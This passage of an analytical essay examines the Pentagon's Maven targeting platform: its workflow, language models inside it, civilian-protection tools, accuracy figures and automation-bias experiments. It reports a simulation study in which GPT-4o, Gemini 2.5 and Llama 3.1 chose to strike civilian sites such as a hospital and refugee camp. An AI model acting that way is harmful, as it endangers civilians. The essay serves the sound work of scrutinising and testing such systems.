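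Google was an early partner in Project Maven but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it soon afterwards and has been the main contractor since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. "Maven" alone still refers to the whole programme, including the computer-vision models that label objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see those labels alongside other data.

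The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the platform in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). By 2022 the corps had made it central to its targeting, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences. The platform has grown partly by absorbing older tools. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" data systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

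On 9 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which would make it a permanent programme with its own budget line. The contract had already grown from $480 million in 2024 to a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Probasco told the same outlet that the armed services do not really take on training and maintenance for a system until it has this status, and that this was why Maven had no formalised training. If she is right, Maven became central to a war before the services had organised training for it.

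Feinberg's memo also moved oversight of the platform to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. That office became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) in November 2026, after President Trump ordered a rebrand. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the SIO to publish as much as its predecessor had.

### How a target passes through the system

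Suppose that the enemy has parked a missile launcher beside the warehouse from the earlier examples.

The process starts with data feeds, which can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. People choose which sources to connect and what to point the cameras at. The software converts the different formats so that they work together.

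Computer-vision models then search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each object they recognise, giving its position and a label such as "launcher". An analyst confirms or rejects each result. Wrong labels are fairly easy to reject because the box draws the analyst's eye, but a missed object has no box, so the analyst may never look at that part of the image. Labels are also more useful for launchers, which are recognisable from above, than for buildings. A warehouse can look the same whether it holds missiles or flour, so analysts still need other intelligence to find out what it is used for.

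Next, the software puts the detections on a single map, with the positions of friendly forces and information about civilians. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it. People then have to judge whether an intercepted call, a radar return and a yellow box all concern the same launcher.

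A user selects the launcher on the map and nominates it as a target. US doctrine still requires people to validate it against the law of war and the rules of engagement. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has denied that AI picks the targets (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). His denial is a fair description of the nomination step, but when a camera has filmed thousands of objects, the software strongly influences which of them a person considers.

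A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could attack the launcher. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and picks one. The criteria CSIS lists from those demonstrations do not include expected harm to civilians, so someone has to add the collateral damage estimate separately.

After approval, a user can order the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that staff had previously needed "about eight or nine systems" to get from a detection to an attack. Using one system leaves fewer chances to copy a coordinate wrongly. It may also remove some points at which someone in another office would have looked at the target and questioned it. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if Maven went from proposing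 targets for people to review to being the platform forces use to carry out the attack.

Finally, the user watches the result through the same feeds, which the software supplies. People judge the damage and decide whether to strike again. An overhead camera can show that the launcher is burning, but not who was inside the building next to it.

CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but the evidence it cites is about how many targets staff handled and how few people the work required.

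### What language models do inside it

Since 2024 Maven has also contained language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which Palantir supplies through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Documents CSIS reviewed describe three tools: one analyses files that users upload, one gives users assistants with access to their organisation's information, and one lets users build small automated functions without writing code. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's technology chief at the agency that analyses US satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time, help interpret the enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

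An analyst could, for example, ask which buildings near the warehouse had trucks visiting at night this month. The output is text, and the analyst has to trace it back to the imagery to decide whether it is right. If the analyst reads only the summary and the model has left out the children who walk through the gate each morning, the children may not be considered at any later stage.

The first of these models was Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir began bringing to classified networks in November 2024. News reports cited by CSIS said US forces used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. Air Force Times reported that Pentagon staff used it to build automated workflows and that developers had created agents to sift through large amounts of data. In these accounts, Claude helped people handle information, and people still gave approval.

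Claude is no longer used in Maven. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, neither of which covers software that helps people choose targets. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That month Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He said that Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster.

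In October Sankar gave a longer list for the whole department: models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. According to Stan, people who build AI applications choose the model themselves. Two units may therefore ask the same question about a building and get answers from different models. Any test of how well "the AI in Maven" handles information about civilians would have to specify the model and the month. Michael compared models on speed and what users liked, and did not say which made fewer mistakes.

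### Allied versions

NATO bought its own version, MSS NATO, in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations. Britain is building a "digital targeting web" to connect its sensors and weapons, and in 2025 the British Army tested ASGARD, a system with the same purpose, in Estonia. Later that year the Ministry of Defence agreed a partnership with Palantir. France has paid domestic companies to develop a military data platform, Artemis.IA. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender in the same broad family of software, though they stress that the systems differ substantially.

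A shared platform could protect civilians in a way that national systems cannot, by helping allies share what they know about civilian sites. If a French aid team tells its own army that a building is now a clinic, that information has to pass through intelligence-sharing rules before a US or British planner sees it, and the US process is notoriously slow. Maven has a tool that tracks those rules and requests and sends out material cleared for release, with a language model to help staff search the policies. Each country would still apply its own rules of engagement.

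### How the software could spare civilians

In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski made the most developed case for using AI to protect civilians, drawing on several thousand incidents of civilian harm. They examined what had gone wrong and which of those problems existing AI techniques could address. They proposed starting with four functions: alerts for people near a target, alerts for changes since the collateral damage estimate, alerts that an operator is following the wrong vehicle, and recognition of protected symbols.

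The first proposal is to have software watch the area around a target and send an alert whenever a person appears, because operators concentrating on the target can miss someone walking towards it. This can help only if a camera covers the area, the person is visible, and the alert reaches someone in time to stop the attack. It would have done little in the west Mosul strike, where there was no video surveillance and the victims were indoors. Palantir's Target Workbench, which the US Air Force uses, has optional AI that marks possible civilians for the user to confirm or reject, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. The magazine saw this feature in a demonstration, so its account does not show how often crews turn it on in combat.

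The second proposal addresses the problem of old information. When staff prepare an estimate, they may use imagery that is up to 90 days old. Software could compare it with a picture taken just before the strike and point out differences, such as extra cars outside a building. It might also reveal that a militia post has become a school again, if the change is visible from above, such as a new playground. It would not detect a change only in who uses the rooms. Nor would it correct an earlier mistake. If the building was already a school when the first picture was taken, but analysts labelled it a militia post, the software would find no change to report. CSIS's list of six baseline capabilities for Maven, which is not exhaustive, does not include an alert of this kind.

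An operator can also mistake one vehicle for another, for example by following the wrong white van after two pass under a bridge. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that software could recognise that the van on the screen is not the one the operator was tracking. The images would have to be sharp enough to tell the two apart, and no such warning appears in the public accounts of Maven. The fourth function they suggest, recognising a red cross or red crescent, is further along. Field experiments by Australia's armed forces showed that it could be useful. A symbol does not prove that a place is protected, because an enemy may misuse it, and many schools and clinics display none. However, a false alarm usually leads only to a second look.

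Software could also find errors in the no-strike list. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, as described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, searches the worldwide no-strike list and any other data the customer has added for entries within a circle around a proposed target. Palantir says the official list can be out of date, and its engineers suggest adding phone locations, social media posts, and reports from aid groups. Those reports often come as PDFs or photographs that nobody has time to read during a fast campaign, but AI can extract the place names and dates. If the list codes a building as an office but an aid group's report from last month describes a maternity ward there, the tool can show the user both.

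This works only if the second source is independent. Five databases that copied the same outdated entry will agree and still be wrong. The customer also chooses the search radius, the data and the number of checks. A search within 150 metres will not find a hospital 200 metres away, however good the data. If the user cancels one strike but nobody corrects the list, the next team to look at the building starts with the same error. Palantir has shown the product publicly, and its engineers have described what customers can choose, but their description does not cover what US commands actually chose in Iran.

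Fifth, AI could suggest a smaller weapon or a less dangerous way to attack. It would need good data on the effects of each weapon and on the people nearby, and the smaller weapon would have to be available and still able to destroy the target. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could also improve the forecasts by taking better account of terrain and local building materials. No AI tool that recommends the least harmful option is publicly known to be in use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include the choice of weapon in a planning system they propose, but the system does not yet exist.

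Such a tool would also have to rank its options by the right measure. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot in Afghanistan, saw a US Army convoy come under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed an airstrike on the buildings in self-defence, but Cantwell and another pilot decided against it because 500-pound bombs would also have destroyed the neighbouring houses and the enemy's fire was doing little damage. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived fifteen minutes later and took out the firing positions, whereas a program that ranked aircraft by time to strike would have put Cantwell's F-16 first.

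Lewis and Ilachinski checked their ideas against a US drone strike in Kabul and found several that might have addressed its causes. They called this a validating step and said much more work was needed. Their caution is reasonable, because it is easier to choose the right alert once an investigation has explained the mistake. Their main doubt was about motive, since they did not see any militaries seeking to field capabilities for their value in protecting civilians. They noted that even precision bombs were bought to hit military targets more effectively.

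### The Pentagon's own protective tools

At least one part of the Pentagon then tried to build such capabilities. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a small unit that supports the US civilian harm programme, developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven. The civilian environment means the people in an area and the places and services they depend on. Staff can view the layer on the same map as the enemy's positions. The centre designed it to support targeting, intelligence and civil affairs, the army's work with local populations. According to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), specialists adapted it for army corps, for work with NATO partners in Europe and for the staff of regional commands.

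This addresses a weakness in the older method, in which one expert estimates the blast and relies on others to know what the buildings are. If the map shows a clinic, the intelligence analyst, the weapons planner and the lawyer can all see it. A defence official told The Intercept that the tool provided a "better layer of protection" (*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). Somebody has to keep the layer current, but in 2025 the department cut the centre's staff by about two-thirds or more. The annual report describes exercises and adaptations for different users, but no strike that the layer changed or stopped.

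The centre also built a prototype AI assistant to help staff analyse information about civilians. The centre loaded its guidance and reference material into AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, and worked with a company to pilot a version connected to Maven. According to the annual report, the pilot let civil affairs staff in the XVIII Airborne Corps' 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise cut the time they took to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent. Three other Army corps headquarters then asked for access to enhanced versions.

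The Intercept paraphrased this as a 97 per cent cut in the time needed "to produce civilian assessments". That phrase is easily confused with a civilian harm assessment, which in the US military is usually an inquiry into whether a strike hurt anyone. The exercise measured how quickly one staff section confirmed information about the civilian environment, which is an earlier and narrower task. The department did not publish the number of hours before and after, so the cut could have been from ten hours to 18 minutes, or from one hour to less than two minutes. It also did not publish how often the confirmed information was correct.

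The result could still be important. Suppose that validating the information for a town normally takes a week. Air missions are planned about three days ahead, so the information would arrive too late for the first round of strikes. A 97 per cent cut would shorten validation to about five hours, soon enough for planners to use the information. The assistant would then spare civilians by giving planners correct information they would otherwise have lacked. If validation originally took an hour, the information would have arrived in time anyway, and the assistant would mostly save staff time.

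### What happens to the saved time

The last and most general mechanism is freeing people to check information by having software collect and sort it. The military's best argument for this relies on Cukor's estimate that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data. If the software removes only that part of the work, a strike can take far less time to prepare while the analyst spends as long thinking about it as before.

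Cukor's estimate can illustrate the choice. Suppose a team has 100 hours and used to spend them all on one target, 97 on gathering data and 3 on analysis. Suppose also that new software cuts the gathering to 7 hours per target.

| How the team uses the saved time | Targets in 100 hours | Gathering per target | Analysis per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 1 | 97 hours | 3 hours |
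| All on more targets | 10 | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| Divided | 5 | 7 hours | 13 hours |
| All on checking | 1 | 7 hours | 93 hours |

If the team spends all the saved time on more targets, each one gets as much thought as before, but the total number of mistakes will grow with the number of targets unless the better data reduce the error rate. If it splits the time between adding targets and studying each one longer, each target gets more than four times as much analysis, but there are five times as many targets. A commander could also keep the number of targets the same and cut most of the analysts.

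In Iran, some of the gain appears to have gone into more strikes. In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, Sankar said that planning had taken a fraction of the time needed in earlier conflicts of that scale and that the US had carried out more than twice as many strikes per day. He later told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person could now do it in four hours, as Stan reported. If two weeks means 80 working hours, the staff time per strike has fallen from four hours to about 14 seconds, which is too short to check a building for civilians. Perhaps Sankar meant only the work of assigning aircraft and timings, and other people had already done the checks. In that case, the time was saved in a part of the process that does little to protect civilians, and how carefully the targets were checked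 depends on how long those other people had.

The retired general David Deptula cited slow approvals in arguing against strict casualty limits. Planners told him that in 2015 getting a target in Syria approved could take more than 45 days, because some strikes required certainty that no civilian would be hurt. Better software might give commanders that assurance sooner. Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that tools like Palantir's are "very, very useful", but that the main limit in Afghanistan had been policy rather than a lack of intelligence or technology. He did not expect to use such tools at all to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, when there might be thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day.

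A defence official told the same magazine that relying on speed carries "a much higher risk for civilians", and that in a large war even a small reduction in harm would be worthwhile. Spink saw a tension between the speed AI offers and the need to check thoroughly who lives near a target. She pointed to Israel's war in Gaza, where the armed forces reportedly used AI to find new targets after using up the list they had compiled before the war.

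Software can make some checks hard to skip. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check requires operators to search the data before they continue. A command can require several such searches for each target, or only one with a small radius. The software does not determine how many strikes a commander orders or how long an analyst must look at a building before confirming what it is. Because users confirm labels and order strikes on the same platform, the military could in principle record how many minutes people spent on each target. The Pentagon has published the number of targets it struck, but not how long people spent on each one.

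## Tests of the software: accuracy, speed and what goes unmeasured

Public tests of Maven have measured how fast a team can work with it, how many people the team needs and how often the software recognises an object. No published test has measured whether civilians are safer when a military uses it. The military mostly cites the results on speed and staffing, which are the most impressive.

### Twenty people and two thousand

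The best-known result comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that the corps' 20-person cell using Maven matched the performance of the 2,000-person cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many in the military regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US history.

The comparison has no control group. One team worked in an exercise and the other in a war twenty years earlier, with older computers and slower data links. Some of the gain must come from putting all the data on one screen, which doesn't require AI. To isolate the AI's effect, the corps could have given a second team the same exercise and screen with the AI switched off. CSET left out details of the system because it is in operational use, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how similar the two teams'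 workloads were.

A team can also match another team's output while making more mistakes. Suppose the 2003 cell wrongly approved one target in a hundred and the new cell wrongly approves three. If both handle the same number of targets a day, a measure of output would rate them equally, even though the new cell has tripled the number of wrong strikes.

Later figures are also about speed. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses US satellite imagery, told a conference that in an exercise one targeting cell had cut the time from detection to attack from hours to minutes. According to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), he added that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, each person in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds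 per decision if one person made each decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to examine every target.

### The 60 per cent figure

In 2024 Bloomberg published figures for Maven's accuracy. According to the newsletter summary *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Maven's training images were mostly of deserts, and it did worse in other landscapes.

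These figures are out of date, because the software has changed a great deal since 2024. CSIS writes that "by all accounts" Maven's performance has improved dramatically, and NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the current models tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". But there seems to be no public figure from 2025 or 2026 to replace the 60 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* credits CSIS with a finding that "AI-assisted targeting error propagation" reaches 25 per cent in variable conditions. That could mean a quarter of targets are wrong, or that a quarter of the software's errors get past the people checking it. Without a definition, the 25 per cent can't be compared with the earlier 60 per cent.

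A current figure would matter more now than in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence. If no analyst checks a report before it goes out, the first person who could catch an error is the commander planning to act on it.

### What an accuracy figure means

"Correct 60 per cent of the time" can refer to a detector's recall, which is the share of real military objects it finds, or its precision, which is the share of its alerts that are correct. A detector that finds 60 of the 100 launchers in an area has a recall of 60 per cent, however many false alarms it raises.

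The two kinds of error have very different consequences for civilians. If the software overlooks a launcher, the launcher survives, which is bad for the attacker and anyone its missiles hit. If it mistakes a farm lorry for a launcher, the driver may die. A target detector therefore needs high precision to protect civilians, while a tool that warns of people near a target needs high recall, because anyone it misses gets no warning.

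Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on how common military objects are in the footage as well as on the software. Suppose a drone films 1,000 objects, of which 5 per cent are military, and a detector is right 90 per cent of the time on military and civilian objects alike. It correctly flags 45 of the 50 military objects and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 civilian ones. Only 45 of the 140 alerts, or 32 per cent, are correct.

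The same detector does much better or worse in other places:

| Share of objects that are military | Correct alerts per 1,000 objects | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The top row might describe a stretch of sea that commercial ships have left, and the bottom row a busy town. If only 5 per cent of objects are military, the detector could raise at most five false alarms among 950 civilian objects for 90 per cent of its alerts to be right, which means identifying civilian objects correctly 99.5 per cent of the time.

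US officers seem to have this difference in mind. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson said that people in the military expect to accept more error from algorithms in a Pacific naval war than in a city. In a sea zone that civilian ships have had time to leave, software that can detect an object but not identify it might be good enough. A commander who relied on a precision figure from sea trials when fighting in a city would be badly misled.

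Many detectors also attach a confidence score to each label. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the labels marked "90 per cent" are right. But scores that are calibrated in one place can be misleading in another. If engineers tested the detector above on images where half the objects were military, 90 per cent of its alerts would be correct, and the engineers might reasonably display that number. Over the area where 5 per cent of objects are military, the screen would still show 90 per cent, but two in three alerts would be false.

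Shelby Pierson, NGA's former director for analysis, favours much wider use of computer vision, but writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that there is limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty. An analyst who sees a confidence score of 90 per cent therefore has little official guidance on whether that is enough to act on or what else to check.

### When a human check helps

The military responds to concerns about false alarms by saying that people confirm every label. This is a reasonable but incomplete answer. As Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a false identification by a decision-support system harms someone only if a person accepts it and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon has no such step.

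How much the check helps depends on where the person's information comes from. In the example, 95 of the 140 alerts were false. Suppose analysts compare each alert with intercepted radio traffic, which does not depend on how the object looks, and this check is also right nine times out of ten. They would keep about 40 of the 45 real targets and about 10 of the 95 false alerts, so roughly four out of five of the remaining alerts would be correct.

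Now suppose they only look at the same image again. Many of the false alarms are lorries that look like launchers from above, and they look like launchers to the analysts too. If the analysts reject 20 of the 95 and keep all the real targets, 120 alerts remain, and 75 of those are still false. Precision has gone from 32 to 38 per cent. Every alert has had human confirmation in both cases, and an official could truthfully say so. (All these figures are invented.)

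People and software sometimes make different mistakes with the same image and can then correct each other. In an interview, Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson described an operation in Somalia in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. The Bloomberg figures don't measure this benefit because they give separate scores for analysts and software. A more useful test would score analysts working with the software and count the civilian objects they wrongly confirmed.

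Manson also said that judging whether staff vet targets adequately would require the military to disclose how long each decision takes and how many information sources support it. That count should include only independent sources. It also matters whether analysts feel free to overrule the machine, because people tend to trust automated advice too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

### From the test to the battlefield

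A detector learns from labelled images and tends to fail on things that look different from them. The first Maven algorithms that US forces used in Somalia processed each video frame separately, so the boxes around objects flickered on and off. They also flagged nearly everything. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using them. The project then sent someone who knew how drone analysts work to help them fine-tune the display. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. A test that counted only correct detections would not have revealed that problem.

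Manson told Bateman that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the software wasn't adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. US staff gathered new satellite images and asked technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and the results improved. The software failed in a new setting, but engineers could adapt it much faster than an army can train new analysts.

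Even a well-trained model can fail for mundane reasons. When engineers tried to put Maven's algorithms on small unmanned boats, spray on the lens sometimes made the software lose track of a ship. Enemies also try to cause failures. Pierson writes that labels used for targeting need continual updating for new vehicle variants and kinds of camouflage. They must also be more specific than those for general intelligence. An analyst writing about troop movements may only need to know that an object is a tank, but a targeteer may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90.

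The most important gap for civilians may be what engineers leave out of the training data. Pierson stresses that "negative examples", images of things that are not targets, often matter as much as positive ones. A detector trained on thousands of rocket launchers but very few cranes, fire engines or cement mixers has had little chance to learn how a launcher differs from other long vehicles with something on the back. If the test images have the same gap, the detector will still pass its test. Security classification rules make the problem harder to fix because they often keep developers from seeing the images they would need to retrain a model.

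A model retrained overnight may perform better in snow but worse in a town, and nobody will know until somebody tests it again. In 2024 NGA began to accredit imagery models, evaluating how a programme develops and tests them (NGA, 2024). *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (ISS Tracker, 2026) reported that by May 2026 the agency was offering companies a 90-day process to validate their algorithms. If every new version needed 90 days of checks, units could not adapt to a new battlefield in time, but without any checks they would be using a version that had never passed. Pierson proposes authorising the whole cycle, with retraining and performance monitoring written into the approval. That seems sensible, provided that the monitoring includes false alarms on civilian objects.

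### Language models in a simulated war

Language models produce text and advice, so they need a different kind of test. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) placed three of them in simulated air conflicts and counted how often they chose to attack civilian sites. The models were the ordinary commercial versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

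In each simulation, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could take three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from sending messages to bombing. Fifteen of the options were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Each model went through 30 simulations, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

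Drinkall counted strikes on civilian and dual-use sites and gave each type of site a fixed casualty figure, the average from three real attacks. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 casualties and one on a hospital as 210. He used these figures to calculate the average harm per strike on such sites and the harm from the worst single strike in each run.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
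| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

All three models attacked civilian sites, and Llama was significantly more likely than either of the others to do so at least once. Only Llama and Gemini differed significantly in the number of strikes on civilian sites, and the models barely differed on dual-use targets. The region made little difference to strikes on civilian sites. The models' choices became more harmful as the conflicts went on, with the average casualty figure per civilian or dual-use strike rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

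These counts cover all six countries together. With three actions per country per turn, a simulation could contain up to 252 actions, so Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes would be about 1.4 per cent of the maximum. Even at that rate, two out of three simulations included at least one attack on a civilian site. A tool that gave unlawful advice once in seventy suggestions would be alarming in a headquarters that handles hundreds of targets a day.

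The simulation cannot show how often language models in Maven endanger civilians. Drinkall's models acted as governments and carried out their own decisions, whereas those in Maven help staff search and summarise information, and people approve the strikes. Half of the actions Drinkall's models could choose were attacks, which he concedes may have encouraged aggression. He also had no human players for comparison, so officers might have done better or worse in the same game.

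The menu also correctly identified each target, so the test measured whether a model would choose to bomb a target labelled as a refugee camp. A model that would never do so could still relay a report that wrongly calls the camp a barracks. A test for that error would give a model conflicting documents about a building and check whether its summary mentions the discrepancy.

All three models are now old, and Maven's users have moved to newer ones, which might do better or worse. Anyone with access to the newer models could run the same simulation on them and also test the Pentagon's own safeguards. Manson told Texas Public Radio (2026) that some people in the Pentagon add instructions to their prompts, telling a model to check that it is not recommending escalation. They told her that this controls the problem rather well, but she thought it needed continual testing. Running Drinkall's scenarios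 with and without such an instruction would be a simple way to start.

### Testing against the laws of war

Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that targeting tools can operate within the law. In *Testing the Limits*, they write that AI companies' own safety tests do not cover the law of war or military decision support. They argue that states should test the model together with the data, the screen, the operators, their chain of command and the pace of their work, because a model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do badly when people have seconds to use its answers.

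In an exercise such as Scarlet Dragon, the organisers could hide 50 civilian buildings among several hundred mock targets, some with out-of-date database entries, and count how many are approved by a team using the software and by a team without it. They could then repeat the exercise at twice the pace. This would test distinction directly. To test precautions, they could record whether each team noticed a clinic next door and chose a smaller weapon. Proportionality is harder to score, but they could at least check whether the commander received the right information. These tests would measure mistakes in an exercise rather than deaths in a war, but they would bear much more directly on the claim about civilian harm than a count of staff does.

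The main objection is delay. Pierson argues that the US has plenty of oversight but too few tools in use, while China puts similar systems into service faster and at larger scale. She says officials often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts, and she wants it judged under operational conditions rather than by "abstract performance metrics". CSET studied planning tools and likewise recommends deploying them in command centres during real operations, partly so that engineers get feedback. Hegseth has gone further, describing safety and legal practices as "operational risks", according to Shoker and Dorsey.

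This objection has some merit. If a tool does spot schools that analysts miss, every month of testing leaves those schools less protected, and both camps agree that laboratory scores are a poor guide to performance in the field. But feedback from operations reliably reveals only some errors. Engineers can learn from a wrong label the same day if an analyst rejects it, but if everyone accepts it and the strike goes ahead, they learn of the error only if someone investigates what the bomb hit.

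A military could avoid much of the delay by running new software alongside its existing process for a few weeks, without acting on its results, and then comparing the two. It could also require less proof for tools that only warn about civilians than for tools that propose targets, since a false warning usually wastes a few minutes. Warning tools would still need some testing, because a user may assume no civilians are present when the tool gives no warning.

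Independent staff would need to run any of these trials. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation tests military systems under realistic conditions. Tom's Hardware, citing the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, reported in 2026 that Hegseth had halved the office's staff.

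## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Having a person confirm a machine's suggestions makes civilians safer only if that person notices when a suggestion is wrong. Two opposite errors can undermine this check. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject such advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

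US military history has examples of both relying too heavily on automated systems and wrongly rejecting their output. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) blames faults in the automatic tracking and identification of aircraft, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress.

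Which error is worse for civilians depends on what the tool does.

| | Person follows wrong advice | Person rejects correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that proposes targets | Attack on a civilian site | A military target escapes |
| Tool that warns about civilians | A needless check or delay | Attack despite a correct warning |

To tell the two errors apart, an experimenter has to know whether the advice is right and what the person would have decided without it. Experimenters usually ask for an answer, show advice whose accuracy they control, and then let the person change the answer. Someone who gives up a correct answer for a wrong one shows automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, recommends counting these cases because they exclude mistakes the person would have made anyway. Someone who keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice may be averse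 to algorithms or just stubborn, so some researchers give other participants the same advice from a human.

Changing an answer after receiving advice is not necessarily an error, since the advice may be right. The method also misses errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert.

### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, Britain, France, Russia and China. Participants compared the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

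After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and they chose at random whether the advice was correct. In one of the nine versions of a round, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and more knowledge corrects this.

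The curve alone cannot establish that, because it counts good and bad changes together. Better evidence comes from people who had done poorly in practice. Of the changes these people made because of AI advice, only about half corrected a wrong answer among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. The people with the most background seem to have been better at judging when to follow the advice.

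In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They had invited 529 students from a compulsory course and offered a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice (share of easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
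| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change to match correct AI advice (share of easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
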